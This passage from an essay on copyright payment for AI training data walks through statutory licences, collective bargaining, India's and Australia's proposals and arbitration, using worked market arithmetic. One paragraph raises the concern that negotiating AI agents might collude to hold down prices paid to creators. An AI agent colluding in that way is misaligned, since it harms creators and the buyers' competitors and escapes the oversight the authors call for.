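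Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, estimated that anything more than a negligible payment to each owner would cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". Simple arithmetic gives a total of that size, since paying $5 for each of 20 billion works would cost $100 billion. At a tenth of a cent each, the total falls to $20 million, but someone who wrote a thousand posts would receive $1, which may be less than it costs to identify and pay them. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, called the likely outcome the "worst of both worlds", with fees high enough to exclude all but the largest companies but too low to matter to creators.

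The Copyright Alliance replied that small royalties add up over time. This is true for a photographer with 50,000 pictures in an agency's catalogue, because one payment can cover them all, but it does not help someone who wrote a single restaurant review. The Alliance also said that if volume excused a developer from asking permission, infringers would have an incentive to copy more. That is a strong point about fairness, but it does not make rights holders easier to find.

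Stratton proposes setting such material aside and licensing professional works first. By his figures, though, licences with fifteen news groups would leave about 90 per cent of the web addresses in OpenWebText uncovered. Book and journal publishers would account for some of those, but blogs, forums and reviews would remain. Voluntary licensing may therefore succeed for the works whose makers depend most on payment and still leave a general-purpose model without permission for much of what it uses.

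### Collecting societies, marketplaces and software agents

Intermediaries can reduce the cost of each deal. A collecting society signs up many owners, offers one licence and divides the money. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency has licensed commercial text and data mining since 2024, and it told the Lords committee that it planned a licence for training. Its American counterpart, the Copyright Clearance Center, began licensing companies' internal use of AI in July 2024. Many artists may want to join such schemes, since 84 per cent of those in a DACS survey said they would license their work for training if they were paid. In news, Dow Jones had negotiated AI agreements with nearly 4,000 publishers by the end of 2024. Marketplaces such as Created by Humans aim to do the same for smaller sellers and developers. None of these bodies can license the work of owners who have not joined,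 so some countries extend collective licences to those owners by law.

Jurcys and Fenwick go further and propose letting software negotiate. An AI agent acting for a creator would bargain with an agent acting for a user over access, credit and payment. Their subtitle refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people will bargain to an efficient result if bargaining costs nothing. Agents could make bargaining cheap enough to license works worth too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

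The authors also expect new problems, since agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. They want legal rules, technical standards and institutions to supervise the agents. Collusion is especially worrying when there are few buyers, because developers' agents that learned to match one another's low offers would together behave like one buyer. Agents also need someone to represent, so a forum post by an unknown author has no agent until that author appoints one.

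### What cheaper deals can fix

The article market shows how much a cut in clearance costs could help. Suppose that clearing one article (finding the author, agreeing terms and sending the money) costs the developer 30, and that a collecting society or software agent reduces this to 6. The losses below are measured against the 3,600 that the market would yield with many developers and no clearance costs.

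| Cost of clearing one article | Many developers: articles, and price paid to authors | Value lost | One developer: articles, and price paid to authors | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 1,575 | 30 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 57 | 351 | 38 | 712 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 400 |

When developers compete, cheaper clearance brings back 12 articles and removes most of the loss. Authors share the saving because developers bid some of it into the price, which rises from 45 to 57. A single developer also buys more when clearance gets cheaper, but never more than 40 articles, at a price of 40, because each extra purchase raises the price of all the others however low the clearance cost.

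Competition helps less with existing works, since developers need not outbid one another for them. It may still strengthen an owner's position, because a developer without an archive risks losing users to a rival that has it. The large companies' position also hurts start-ups. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the Lords committee that some smaller rightsholders were reluctant to deal with start-ups because they were holding out for agreements with the makers of larger models.

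Software agents could change the single-buyer result, though creators might not welcome the change. If the developer's agent could work out the least that each author would accept, the developer could pay exactly that. It would then buy all 60 articles and keep the whole gain, as the first section showed. The two sides would still have to agree before the author starts work.

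## A price fixed by law

Collecting societies and software agents make permission cheaper to obtain, while a statutory licence, also called a compulsory licence, removes the need to ask for it. The law lets every developer train on a whole class of works, an authority sets what developers pay, and owners cannot refuse. A developer can train on an old restaurant review without tracing its writer, but someone will still have to trace her to pay her.

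Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, makes a detailed economic case for such a licence in his study for the European Parliament, published in December 2025. An Indian government committee proposed one the same month, and by November 2026 Australia's government was reportedly considering one too.

### From access to payout

The law first has to define which works the licence covers. The Indian committee chose all "lawfully accessed" works. A developer could not rely on the licence to train on pirated copies, and it would presumably still have to pay a newspaper to get past its paywall. Publishers with paywalls would therefore keep the bargaining power that comes from controlling access. Peukert suggests letting non-commercial researchers train for free, with payment due later on any commercial product built on their work.

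The royalty base is the quantity on which developers pay. A fee for each work would require a record of what every developer used and would discourage developers from using existing works. A percentage of revenue avoids both problems. If a developer owes, say, 5 per cent of its sales, training on one more article adds nothing to its bill. The single buyer in the article market would therefore have no reason to stop at 40.

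A revenue royalty also roughly matches what each developer pays to what the works are worth to it, since a start-up with no sales pays nothing. The match is imperfect because sales depend on chips, engineers and marketing as well as training data. A developer that gives its model away may owe nothing even if millions of people use it. A company that builds AI into a search engine or office package has to work out how much of its revenue comes from the AI, or else pay on all of it.

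An authority then sets the percentage. Peukert wants an independent body to choose the lowest rate that keeps enough new works coming and to review it regularly. (How well such bodies choose rates is the subject of a later section.)

Finally, a central body collects the money, deducts its costs and divides the rest. Peukert gathered the 2024 accounts of large European collecting societies, mostly in music and text, and found that overhead averaged 10.1 per cent. The body also needs a rule for dividing the money, because tracing a model's answers back to particular works is unrealistic. It could pay the same for every work, pay more for works with more readers, or estimate shares from samples of training data.

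### Peukert's model

Peukert begins with A, a measure of how much users will pay for AI. He writes it as

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m.

D is the stock of works that exist, and σ is the share of them that developers can train on. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much missing works hurt. The maintenance ratio, μ, is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that go out of date, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponent m measures how much freshness matters.

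He assumes that the stock loses 1.5 per cent of its usefulness each month, so it is half as useful after a little under four years. News loses its value much faster. In one experiment with automated news recommendations, the value of data on readers' clicks halved in 17 hours. He sets m at 0.5, so A falls by about 11 per cent if creators supply 21 per cent fewer works than the stock needs.

AI firms pay a share of their sales into a pool. The money left after overhead funds the return of the flow of new works to the level that keeps the stock fresh. A royalty too low to do this leaves the data stale. Once the royalty reaches the threshold, μ is 1, and a higher rate only raises the price of AI, moves income to creators and adds to overhead. The best rate is therefore at the threshold or just above it.

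Total welfare in the model is what users gain from AI beyond what they pay, plus AI firms' profits and creators' royalties, minus the costs of the extra works and of administration. Transfers, like the 800 that the single buyer took from authors, cancel out. The total changes with the number of new works, the number of people whom a higher price drives away from AI, and the resources spent on administration.

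To quantify this, Peukert used experiments by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, who offered Americans money to give up AI tools and estimated that users gain about $97 billion a year. Peukert estimated AI firms' American revenue at about $2.25 billion, based on OpenAI's figures.

### The simulated results

The simulation gives these annual totals in billions of dollars. Creators' net income is what remains after they pay for the additional works.

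| Rule | Users and AI firms | Creators' net income | Administration | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 99.0 | 0.003 | −0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 56.2 | 32.2 | −3.8 | 84.6 |
| Exception, no payment | 79.8 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out, no payment | 73.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Licensing market, creators' preferred royalty | 25.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 | 63.6 |

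The statutory licence ranks first by $14.2 billion, but paid creators do worst under it. They receive about $2.2 billion, and producing the extra works costs them all but $3 million of it. In the market they would have kept $32.2 billion. Peukert defends the lower amount as making creators whole without overpaying them. He also warns that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. He has put a version online in which anyone can change the assumptions.

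### Which assumptions produce the ranking

Under the licence, royalties and overhead come to about $2.4 billion and AI firms keep $2.3 billion, so the "modest" royalty takes about half of their sales. In the market case, the royalty takes about 97 per cent. Firms can survive this because Peukert assumes that they compete almost perfectly and pass nearly all of the royalty on to users, who value AI at far more than they pay for it. His formulas imply that the licence roughly doubles the price of AI, while the market case raises it more than twentyfold and cuts use by about a quarter.

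The market therefore does worse than the licence mainly because creators charge too much. Peukert also objects that developers cannot clear rights with millions of owners under voluntary licensing, but this adds little to the $14.2 billion gap. Only about 7 in 10,000 owners in LAION, a large image dataset, had opted in, and they did so without payment. But under his formula, practically every owner joins the market for a royalty of just 5 per cent of sales. The market would have done worse if he had modelled clearance as slow and expensive for each work.

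The model is close to the opposite of monopsony. Creators have half the bargaining power, AI firms compete, and no developer holds down the price of licences by buying fewer of them. The harm falls on users through the price of AI. The simulation therefore cannot show how much a statutory licence would help creators who face a dominant buyer. If developers could hold the royalty to 1.8 per cent of sales, Peukert's formula implies that only half of the owners would take part and that A would fall by 86 per cent. The licence's advantage over bargaining would then be much larger, and would come from keeping owners in the market rather than from lowering the price of AI.

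That 86 per cent comes from γ, which Peukert sets at 2.88. At this value, losing 2 per cent of works reduces A by nearly 6 per cent, which is why the opt-out ranks below the plain exception. He estimated γ from how subjects are distributed across the LAION image dataset. The estimate is hard to reconcile with research he cites, which finds that each addition to a dataset improves a model by less than the one before. It also conflicts with Meta's view that training data are highly substitutable. If either is right about general text, a small number of refusals would hardly matter. Peukert answers that the owners who opt out differ from the rest. Most opted-out works come from a few large owners, such as stock-photo sites, so removing them skews what a model learns.

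The licence beats the unpaid exception only because he assumes that unpaid creators produce 21.4 per cent fewer works, a figure from the photo site Unsplash (a later section assesses the evidence from such sites). If creators kept up their output without payment, the exception would produce about $101 billion and come first, because it has no royalty to raise prices and needs no body to distribute money.

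Peukert assumes that a new work costs $1.64, an inflation-adjusted estimate of the cost of producing a song. Most books and news reports cost far more. At ten times the assumed cost, the pool would have to pay out $22 billion. By his formulas, that would take about 93 per cent of AI sales and reduce total welfare to roughly $75 billion, less than under the unpaid exception. The authority would then do better to finance only some of the missing works. Peukert acknowledges that evidence on the cost of additional works is scarce and suggests that regulators give researchers access to data on creators' earnings.

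He also values new works only as training data, leaving out what they are worth to readers, listeners and viewers. Including that value would strengthen the case for paying creators more than his threshold.

### A pool for new articles

In the market for new articles, suppose an authority replaces the price with a royalty that raises 3,600, the sum competing developers would have paid for 60 articles. It shares the money equally among the articles written that year. If authors write n articles, each earns 3,600/n. The nth article costs n to write, so authors keep writing until 3,600/n equals n, at 60 articles earning 60 each. The licence restores all 20 articles that the single buyer had deterred, and the developer cannot cut its bill by using fewer articles.

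If half of the pool, 1,800, goes to the owners of existing articles, the number of existing articles stays the same. The other 1,800 pays for about 42 new articles (42 × 42 is a little under 1,800), only two more than the single buyer obtained.

| Share of the pool paid to new articles | Money for new articles | New articles, and payment for each | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 60 | 0 |
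| Three quarters | 2,700 | about 52 | 64 |
| Half | 1,800 | about 42 | 324 |
| Four ninths | 1,600 | 40 | 400 |
| A quarter | 900 | 30 | 900 |

If less than four ninths of the money goes to new work, authors write fewer articles than they did for the single buyer. Output can fall even if the developer pays more than before and creators as a group receive more. Whether the licence restores output or only moves income depends on how the authority divides the pool.

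Paying for older articles need not reduce output if authors can count on the payments when they write. Suppose the pool pays for every article two years running. Half of each year's money then goes to the previous year's articles, but an author who writes today expects two payments of 30, or 60 in total, and writes as much as before. Output falls when the pool pays for articles written before the scheme began, or when payments come so far in the future that authors disregard them.

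Overhead is a further cost. If administration takes 10 per cent, the remaining 3,240 brings 57 articles. The loss from the three missing articles is only 9, but the 360 spent on administration is also lost. The total loss of 369 is nearly as much as the single buyer's 400 and slightly more than the 351 that competing developers lost when clearing each article cost 6.

Peukert's pool is small partly because it pays only for works that would otherwise be lost. A real collecting body cannot tell which works those are, so it has to pay for every new work. Since the works that would be lost are 21.4 per cent of the total and all works cost nearly the same, this would take nearly five times as much money, about $10 billion. The licence would still do better than the market, but the royalty would exceed 80 per cent of AI sales.

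Equal shares also reward quantity. An author who splits one article into three collects three shares, and so does someone who has a model generate three articles. Paying by readership or sales reduces this problem but sends more of the money to established authors, who may be the least likely to stop writing.

### India's proposal

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published the committee's working paper on 8 December 2025 under the slogan "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". According to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the committee rejected both a wider version of fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use, and a text and data mining exception for commercial developers. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* reported that it refused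 a broad exception because smaller creators in particular would have little control or pay. The committee also rejected a zero-price licence (Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025)).

Developers would instead have a legal right to train on all lawfully accessed works, and owners could not opt out. According to the IP Helpdesk (2025), a European Commission service for businesses, developers would start paying only when they commercialise their AI tools. They would then pay a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue into a central pool run by a new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Developers would also owe royalties for past training, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

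If the royalty were charged on global revenue, a developer could not avoid it by booking its Indian sales elsewhere or by training in another country. But India would also collect on sales in Germany and Brazil, whose governments might want a royalty on the same revenue. If ten countries each charged 5 per cent of global revenue, they would take half of it, and no authority would be responsible for the total.

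The rule for sharing the money is less settled. The committee suggested that CRCAT might consider a work's "general standing or market value", using evidence such as market share and viewing figures. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the proposal, objects that this would create subjective high, medium and low categories. It also predicts endless litigation, since courts could review the rate and owners would compare CRCAT's valuation with what they might have earned in a free market. It further argues that a right to payment conflicts with the wishes of authors who deliberately released their work under free public licences. In the article market, weighting payments by past market value would have much the same effect as paying for existing works, unless new authors could expect to earn a high ranking.

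The committee described lack of access to copyright material as a public interest concern. In *India AI copyright paper*, the lawyer Obhan says it did not explain why the public has a major interest in giving private AI models that access. Peukert's estimate of users' gains is one possible explanation, though he measured gains for American users.

A court ruling has since weakened the proposal. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using the news agency ANI's articles while their case continues. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, and thought that needing licences from multiple sources would make it economically unviable to develop a large language model. Peukert uses a similar argument to support a single licence, but the court's view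 leads to free use. If that view holds, Indian developers have no legal reason to pay until parliament changes the law.

The committee had promised to publish a second paper, on the material that AI produces, by February 2026. On 4 October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it was still not ready. In December 2026 the licence remains a proposal, a year after it was published.

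### What the Australian committee backed

In April 2026 Australia's government was still ruling out a text and data mining exception (Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026)). In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that artists must control the use of their work in AI, including its price. By the autumn, rightsholders understood that the government was considering a statutory licence, an extended collective licence and licensing quotas, as well as the opt-out in the plan leaked in October.

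The parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the governing Labor party and the opposition Coalition both supported a new way of paying artists, while the music industry still opposed any change.

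Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, explains that the committee's Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. The committee did not endorse a statutory licence and left open how payment would work. A statutory licence, a collecting society or compulsory arbitration would all fit. Because the recommendation refers to training "in Australia", a company that trains its models elsewhere might owe nothing.

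The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. On 20 November, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Bansal points out a tension between the two, because a payment scheme is based on the assumption that training may go ahead for a price, whereas the class action would rest on the claim that developers needed consent.

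### Rightsholders' objections and the replies

Most organised rightsholders oppose a statutory licence, even though it would require developers to pay them. In its response to the inquiry, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the Australian music society APRA AMCOS welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent authors, musicians, film companies and news publishers, sent Albanese a longer list of complaints on 2 November.

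Of the objections to a compulsory licence, the loss of the right to refuse is the hardest to meet with money. An author may object to training on principle, or fear that a model will imitate her. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores what users lose, and that a compulsory royalty takes this into account. He also argues that society gains when rightsholders have less bargaining power, and estimates the cost of giving them full power at $35 billion a year. But that estimate depends on creators being able to act together to raise the price of AI for everyone, which a single novelist cannot do. His calibration also sets AI's net harm to owners at zero, so it leaves out losses like those of the publisher in the last section, who was justified in refusing but would be overridden by a licence with no opt-out.

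The coalition also fears that creators will receive a minuscule fraction of what their work is worth. Peukert's own results support this prediction, since creators' net income falls from $32.2 billion to almost nothing. He replies that users pay most of the $32.2 billion and that it brings no more works than the smaller sum. This answers the worry about output but not the complaint about fairness, because a calculation in which transfers cancel out cannot show who deserves the money. For creators who face a dominant buyer, the better comparison may be with what developers pay them now. If that is little or nothing, even a royalty set at Peukert's threshold would be a rise.

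The coalition also warns that voluntary deals would end. Many deals that only grant permission probably would, because the law would already give developers that permission. Deals for paywalled archives, clean files and daily feeds would survive if the licence covered only lawfully accessed works. APRA AMCOS says that no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The society presented this as something for developers to explain, but a supporter of the statutory licence could cite it as evidence that Australia has little voluntary market for the licence to displace.

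Some rightsholders object that a compulsory licence would reward past infringement. An American court raised this concern in 2001 when it refused to impose a compulsory royalty on the music-sharing service Napster, because paying it would have let Napster avoid penalties. Peukert answers that a licence could apply only to future works, leaving lawsuits over older ones untouched. In the article market, that would also send the whole pool to new writing. But it would not give developers the broad access to existing works on which his simulated gains depend.

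Treaties also limit compulsory licences. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright agreement, expressly allows them for broadcasting and for recording music but does not mention AI training. A licence to copy works for training would therefore have to satisfy the convention's general test for exceptions, which requires that it apply only in certain special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Payment helps with the last condition. The other two are harder to meet, because a licence covering all works is hardly a special case, and every voluntary deal makes it easier to argue that selling training rights is normal exploitation. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes that Peukert largely bypasses legal constraints. A companion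 study for the Parliament by the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi covers the law and also recommends a statutory exception, with a right to payment that creators cannot sign away.

In March 2026 the Parliament instead adopted a report calling for voluntary licensing, with 460 of 610 votes in favour, as Anne Bergman-Tahon noted in a comment on the Wolters Kluwer article. A government that still wanted a statutory licence could reduce the treaty problem by applying it only to works by its own nationals published at home, since the convention mainly protects foreign works. But its developers would then need separate permission to use other works.

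## Bargaining together and limiting the dominant buyer

A statutory licence replaces bargaining with a rate set by an authority. Other remedies keep the bargaining but change who takes part and what each side loses by refusing. Their main advantage is that nobody has to calculate the right price. An authority setting a rate for new articles must estimate what they cost to write and what they are worth to developers, then update those estimates as the technology changes. Under the other remedies, creators also keep the right to refuse. Group negotiation might increase output as well. The single buyer in the article market cut its purchases to 40 articles because it was posting one price to authors who could not act together, and it might have no reason to do so if they negotiated as a group.

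*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes this case for everyone who produces information, including people who own no copyright. It calls for guilds or syndicates that would bargain with AI companies through trusted intermediaries, and for technical tools that estimate how much particular data add to a model, so that groups have a better idea how much they can ask for.

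The fullest comparison of these remedies concerns one buyer, Google. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google uses its dominance in search to take publishers' articles for AI without paying, and they consider what a court should order if it agrees. A later section weighs the evidence. Scott Morton was chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division in 2011 and 2012.

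### Separate consent for search and for AI

Google Search sends publishers many of their readers. Since 2024 it has shown AI Overviews, summaries that answer a question at the top of the results page. According to Singh and Scott Morton, a publisher cannot keep its articles out of Google's AI without disappearing from search.

Suppose a publisher earns 30 from search on one article, and AI answers that draw on the article would reduce that by 15. If refusing AI use means leaving search, refusing costs the publisher 30 and consenting costs it 15, so it consents even if Google pays nothing. If the publisher could refuse AI use and stay in search, refusing would cost nothing, and it would not consent for less than 15.

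Singh and Scott Morton would therefore require Google to get separate, opt-in consent from publishers, because they think opt-outs are hard to use, especially for smaller publishers. By the end of 2023, 57 per cent of the websites of established print publications were blocking OpenAI's crawlers (programs that copy web pages), compared with 31 per cent of digital-born outlets, though some digital-born outlets may have wanted the exposure. A technical committee would check that Google did not design the consent screens to steer publishers towards agreeing, and that publishers knew refusing would not affect their search ranking. Publishers could also give partial consent, for instance to training but not to summaries. Creative Commons and the internet company Cloudflare already offer machine-readable signals for such choices, and a court could require Google to honour a standard set of them.

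Singh and Scott Morton consider this remedy necessary but not sufficient, citing what happened in Europe. In 2019 an EU directive gave publishers rights over some online uses of their articles. In response, Google stopped showing extracts unless publishers let it use them for free. Most agreed, because a publisher that refused risked losing readers to those that accepted. Google did not promise to negotiate until the French competition authority stepped in.

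A right to refuse is weak when each publisher uses it alone. If other publishers' articles answer a reader's question equally well, the AI summary will appear anyway, and our publisher may lose 12 of the 15 even if it refuses. Refusing then saves it only 3, so it will accept any offer above 3. If the publishers refused together, they could each save the whole 15.

Consent and payment may also leave creators with fewer customers. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a platform that has to pay for training data raises the price of human work, and keeps raising it as its AI improves until the AI serves the entire market. To keep their buyers, a group of photographers would have to bargain over the platform's prices for photographs as well as the training fee. The result is less relevant to Google, which does not set newspapers' prices.

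### One seller and one buyer

Suppose all the authors in the article market sell through one association, and many competing developers take its price as given. At a price of 80, developers buy 40 articles and pay 3,200. To sell a 41st, the association must cut the price to 79 for everyone, which brings in 3,239. The extra article adds 39 to its income and costs 41 to write, so the association stops at 40. The loss is 400, the same as under the single buyer, but now 800 of income moves from developers to authors.

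If the association sets a price of 80, 80 authors will want to write, and it must decide which 40 of them get contracts. It must also stop outsiders and its own members from undercutting it, because an author whose article costs 41 to write would gladly sell it for 79.

If the association faces a single developer and they bargain over the price and the number of articles together, both do best by agreeing on 60 articles, for the same reason that the developer and the publisher did best with a package of 60. If they split the gain evenly, authors receive 3,600 in total, or 60 per article. This happens to equal the competitive price because the supply and demand curves are equally steep.

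The split depends on what the developer can do if the talks fail. If it can go back to posting a price of 40 to individual authors, it would get 2,400 without a deal and the authors would get 800. An agreement adds 400 to their combined total. If they share that evenly, the developer ends up with 2,600 and the authors with 1,000.

| Arrangement | Articles, and average price | Authors' gain | Developers' gain | Value lost |
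|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authors, one developer | 40 at 40 | 800 | 2,400 | 400 |
| One association, many developers | 40 at 80 | 2,400 | 800 | 400 |
| One association, one developer, agreeing only on a price of 70 | 50 at 70 | 2,250 | 1,250 | 100 |
| One association, one developer, agreeing on a package | 60 at 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| The same, but the developer can buy from separate authors if talks fail | 60 at about 47 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 0 |

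In the last row, joint bargaining restores all the missing articles, but authors recover only a fifth of the 1,000 they lost to the single buyer. To recover the rest, the association must be able to keep its members from selling separately. The third row shows why the contract should set the number of articles as well as the price. If it sets only the price and the developer then chooses how many to buy, the developer buys 60 articles only when the price is exactly 60.

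Deadlock is another risk. If the developer buys nothing while the sides argue, and nobody writes the missing articles later, each week loses 69 of the year's 3,600 articles. A six-week deadlock would lose more articles than having a single buyer did in a year.

Charging for each work can lead developers to use fewer works. For existing works, collecting societies usually avoid this by selling a blanket licence, one fee for everything in the catalogue. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, describes the main appeal of blanket licences for AI as lower transaction costs. They can also increase the number of works used. For example, a catalogue of 80 existing articles might be worth 6,400 to a large developer. At 60 per article, the developer pays 3,600 and leaves 20 articles unused. For a flat fee of 4,000, it uses all 80, and both sides are better off. A start-up that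 values the catalogue at 800 would not pay 4,000, so the society would need a lower fee for small developers.

Singh and Scott Morton advise against a single bargaining body for all publishers, although it would stop Google from playing one publisher off against another. A few large publishers might take control of the body and write terms that suit their own business, and outlets that do not yet exist would have no say. They also fear that it would come too late, because Google has already trained on years of articles and could produce substitutes. That last objection is weaker for grounding, since a model needs current news to answer questions about recent events. The arithmetic above does not rule out the other two problems, because it assumes that authors differ only in their costs.

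### Permission to bargain together

Competition law generally forbids rival sellers to agree on prices, and the association that sold 40 articles at 80 shows why. A court cannot easily tell whether sellers who do so are resisting a dominant buyer or exploiting competing buyers. In her lecture slides *Generative AI* (2025), the Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson therefore asks whether copyright owners would need an antitrust exemption to set joint prices for training.

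American antitrust law already has some exemptions. Unions have partial immunity when they bargain for workers, and the Capper-Volstead Act protects farmers who sell through cooperatives. Most novelists and photographers work for themselves, so they cannot safely rely on the union exemption. In music, the societies ASCAP and BMI license songs for the whole industry under court orders, and a judge can set the rate if a society and a customer disagree. Australia's news bargaining code expressly lets publishers negotiate with platforms individually or together.

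Singh and Scott Morton propose that a court could let publishers bargain together, within narrow limits, as part of a judgment against Google. They call this a "plausible and relatively nonintrusive remedy". Publishers would form several groups according to what they publish. Sports and financial news sites, for example, might care most about grounding, and recipe sites about long-term reuse. Each group could discuss only the terms for AI use, and agreements on subscriptions, advertising rates or output would remain illegal. No group could hold more than, say, 15 to 20 per cent of the relevant content, traffic or search visibility, so that groups would have to compete for small publishers and no coalition of big names could set terms for everyone.

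The cap greatly reduces the risk of a cartel. Suppose the authors in the article market form five equal groups, and each group decides how many articles to sell to competing developers while taking the others' sales as given. Together the groups sell about 55 articles at a price of about 65, and the loss is 30, compared with 400 under a single cartel.

Against a single developer, though, the cap costs authors money. If one group withdraws its 12 articles, the developer still has the other 48, and the missing 12 are worth 792 to it, or 66 each, which is less than the average of 90 across all 60. The 12 articles cost 360 to write, so an even split of the gain gives the group 576, or 48 per article. All 60 articles still appear, but the five groups collect 2,880 in total, compared with 3,600 for one association with full control of its members. Whether a cap of 20 per cent is too low therefore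 depends on whether the main worry is creators' income or the fees that smaller developers would have to pay.

### Extended collective licences

A society that represents only its members cannot offer a developer a complete catalogue. Under an extended collective licence, the society negotiates terms for its members, and the law applies those terms to everyone else who owns the same kind of work, unless they opt out. Including owners who never hear of the scheme matters a great deal, because very few owners opt in, as the LAION image dataset showed. The right to leave limits the society's power, because an owner who dislikes the terms can sell separately or refuse altogether.

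Nordic countries have used such licences since the early 1960s, first for broadcasting, and their collecting societies now license AI-related uses as well. In *Licensing works for AI*, the Finnish lawyer Viveca Still (2026) writes that the societies extend licences to uses that copyright exceptions already cover, and questions whether this complies with the EU directive on how collecting societies must conduct their licensing. In her view, developers clearly need permission for protected works that appear in a model's output and clearly need none for copying that an exception allows, but nobody is sure how far the exceptions reach for generative AI. Some customers may willingly pay for certainty, but a society with no competitors can also charge for permission that its customers do not need, which transfers income without adding any works.

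Article 12 of the 2019 directive lets EU countries introduce extended licences where getting individual permission is "typically onerous and impractical". The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) describes this as possibly the most balanced compromise, and reports that collecting societies prefer it. Spain's government was the first to try, publishing a draft decree in November 2024, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft would have required developers to stop using an opted-out work within ten working days, but did not explain how they could do so once a model had trained on it.

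The directive's own exception also limits a national scheme, because it lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. National law cannot override that exception, so an extended licence can cover only works whose owners have made a reservation. Extended licences are meant to cover authors who do nothing, but here the licence leaves those authors out and developers can use their work for free. An author who wants to be paid must opt out of the exception and stay in the licence, and one who wants to refuse altogether must opt out of both.

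Other difficulties would remain even if the EU changed the exception. A licence under Article 12 applies only in the country that adopts it, but developers train across borders. A developer that already has a direct deal with a publisher might pay twice. And if the licence covers only the copying involved in training, the developer is still liable if its model reproduces a passage word for word, which filtering cannot entirely prevent.

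### What the European Parliament asked for

In its resolution of 10 March 2026, the Parliament chose voluntary collective licences, one sector at a time. It asked the European Commission to encourage them and to have the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers trade marks and designs, manage opt-outs. It also called for full transparency about training data and a presumption that developers that do not comply have infringed copyright. The presumption would strengthen creators' bargaining position more directly than a register, because a developer that kept its training data secret would have to prove that it had not infringed.

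The resolution came out of a report by the German MEP Axel Voss, which the Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted in January. The committee rejected a global licence that would let developers train AI models in return for a flat payment. It also wanted news publishers to be able to refuse to let their work be used for training, and asked the Commission to consider payment for past use. The resolution has no legal force. Only the Commission can propose the legislation, and it did not plan to review the 2019 directive before June 2026.

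The first part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) argues that voluntary licences will not be enough. They cover only owners who know about them and choose to join, and small creators often lack the time. A 2025 questionnaire by the Council of the EU found that licences from collecting societies for AI training were still rare. The societies also have little bargaining power, since AI companies can go directly to the owners of large collections. The article suggests starting with standard licence information attached to each work and automatic records of use. It notes that online advertising systems already process billions of tiny transactions a day. Such systems could make it cheaper to pay authors, but they would not give AI developers a reason to do so.

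### When one side will not negotiate

A right to bargain is of little use if the buyer can refuse to negotiate. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026) proposes compulsory arbitration for such cases. It is a draft resolution from a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The draft, prepared by the Danish politician Mogens Jensen and published on 1 April, calls on member states to adopt the scheme in their own law.

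Jensen follows a Danish model, which borrows from Australia, where the threat of arbitration led Google and Meta to negotiate. One side can ask the culture minister for arbitration if the other breaks off talks, refuses to start them or seems unlikely to reach a deal, and the other side then has to take part. Each submits a final offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it.

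This rule discourages extreme offers. Suppose the dispute is over the 60 new articles, and the arbitrator thinks 3,600 is fair. If the authors ask for 5,000 and the developer offers 2,000, the arbitrator picks 5,000 because it is closer. The developer would have won with 2,500. Neither side knows the arbitrator's figure, so both have a reason to be moderate, and many will prefer to settle. The rule works less well if the arbitrator has a poor idea of the fair price, or if one side has far better information than the other.

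Under the Danish model, the arbitrator considers what the content is worth to the platform and what it cost to produce, along with effects on competition and society. In the article market, the content is worth 5,400 to the platform and cost 1,800 to produce, so a deal makes sense only at a price between the two. But an award cannot help creators if the platform would rather drop their work than pay for it. Jensen's report therefore mentions a possible duty on platforms to carry news, which would greatly increase the state's control over them.

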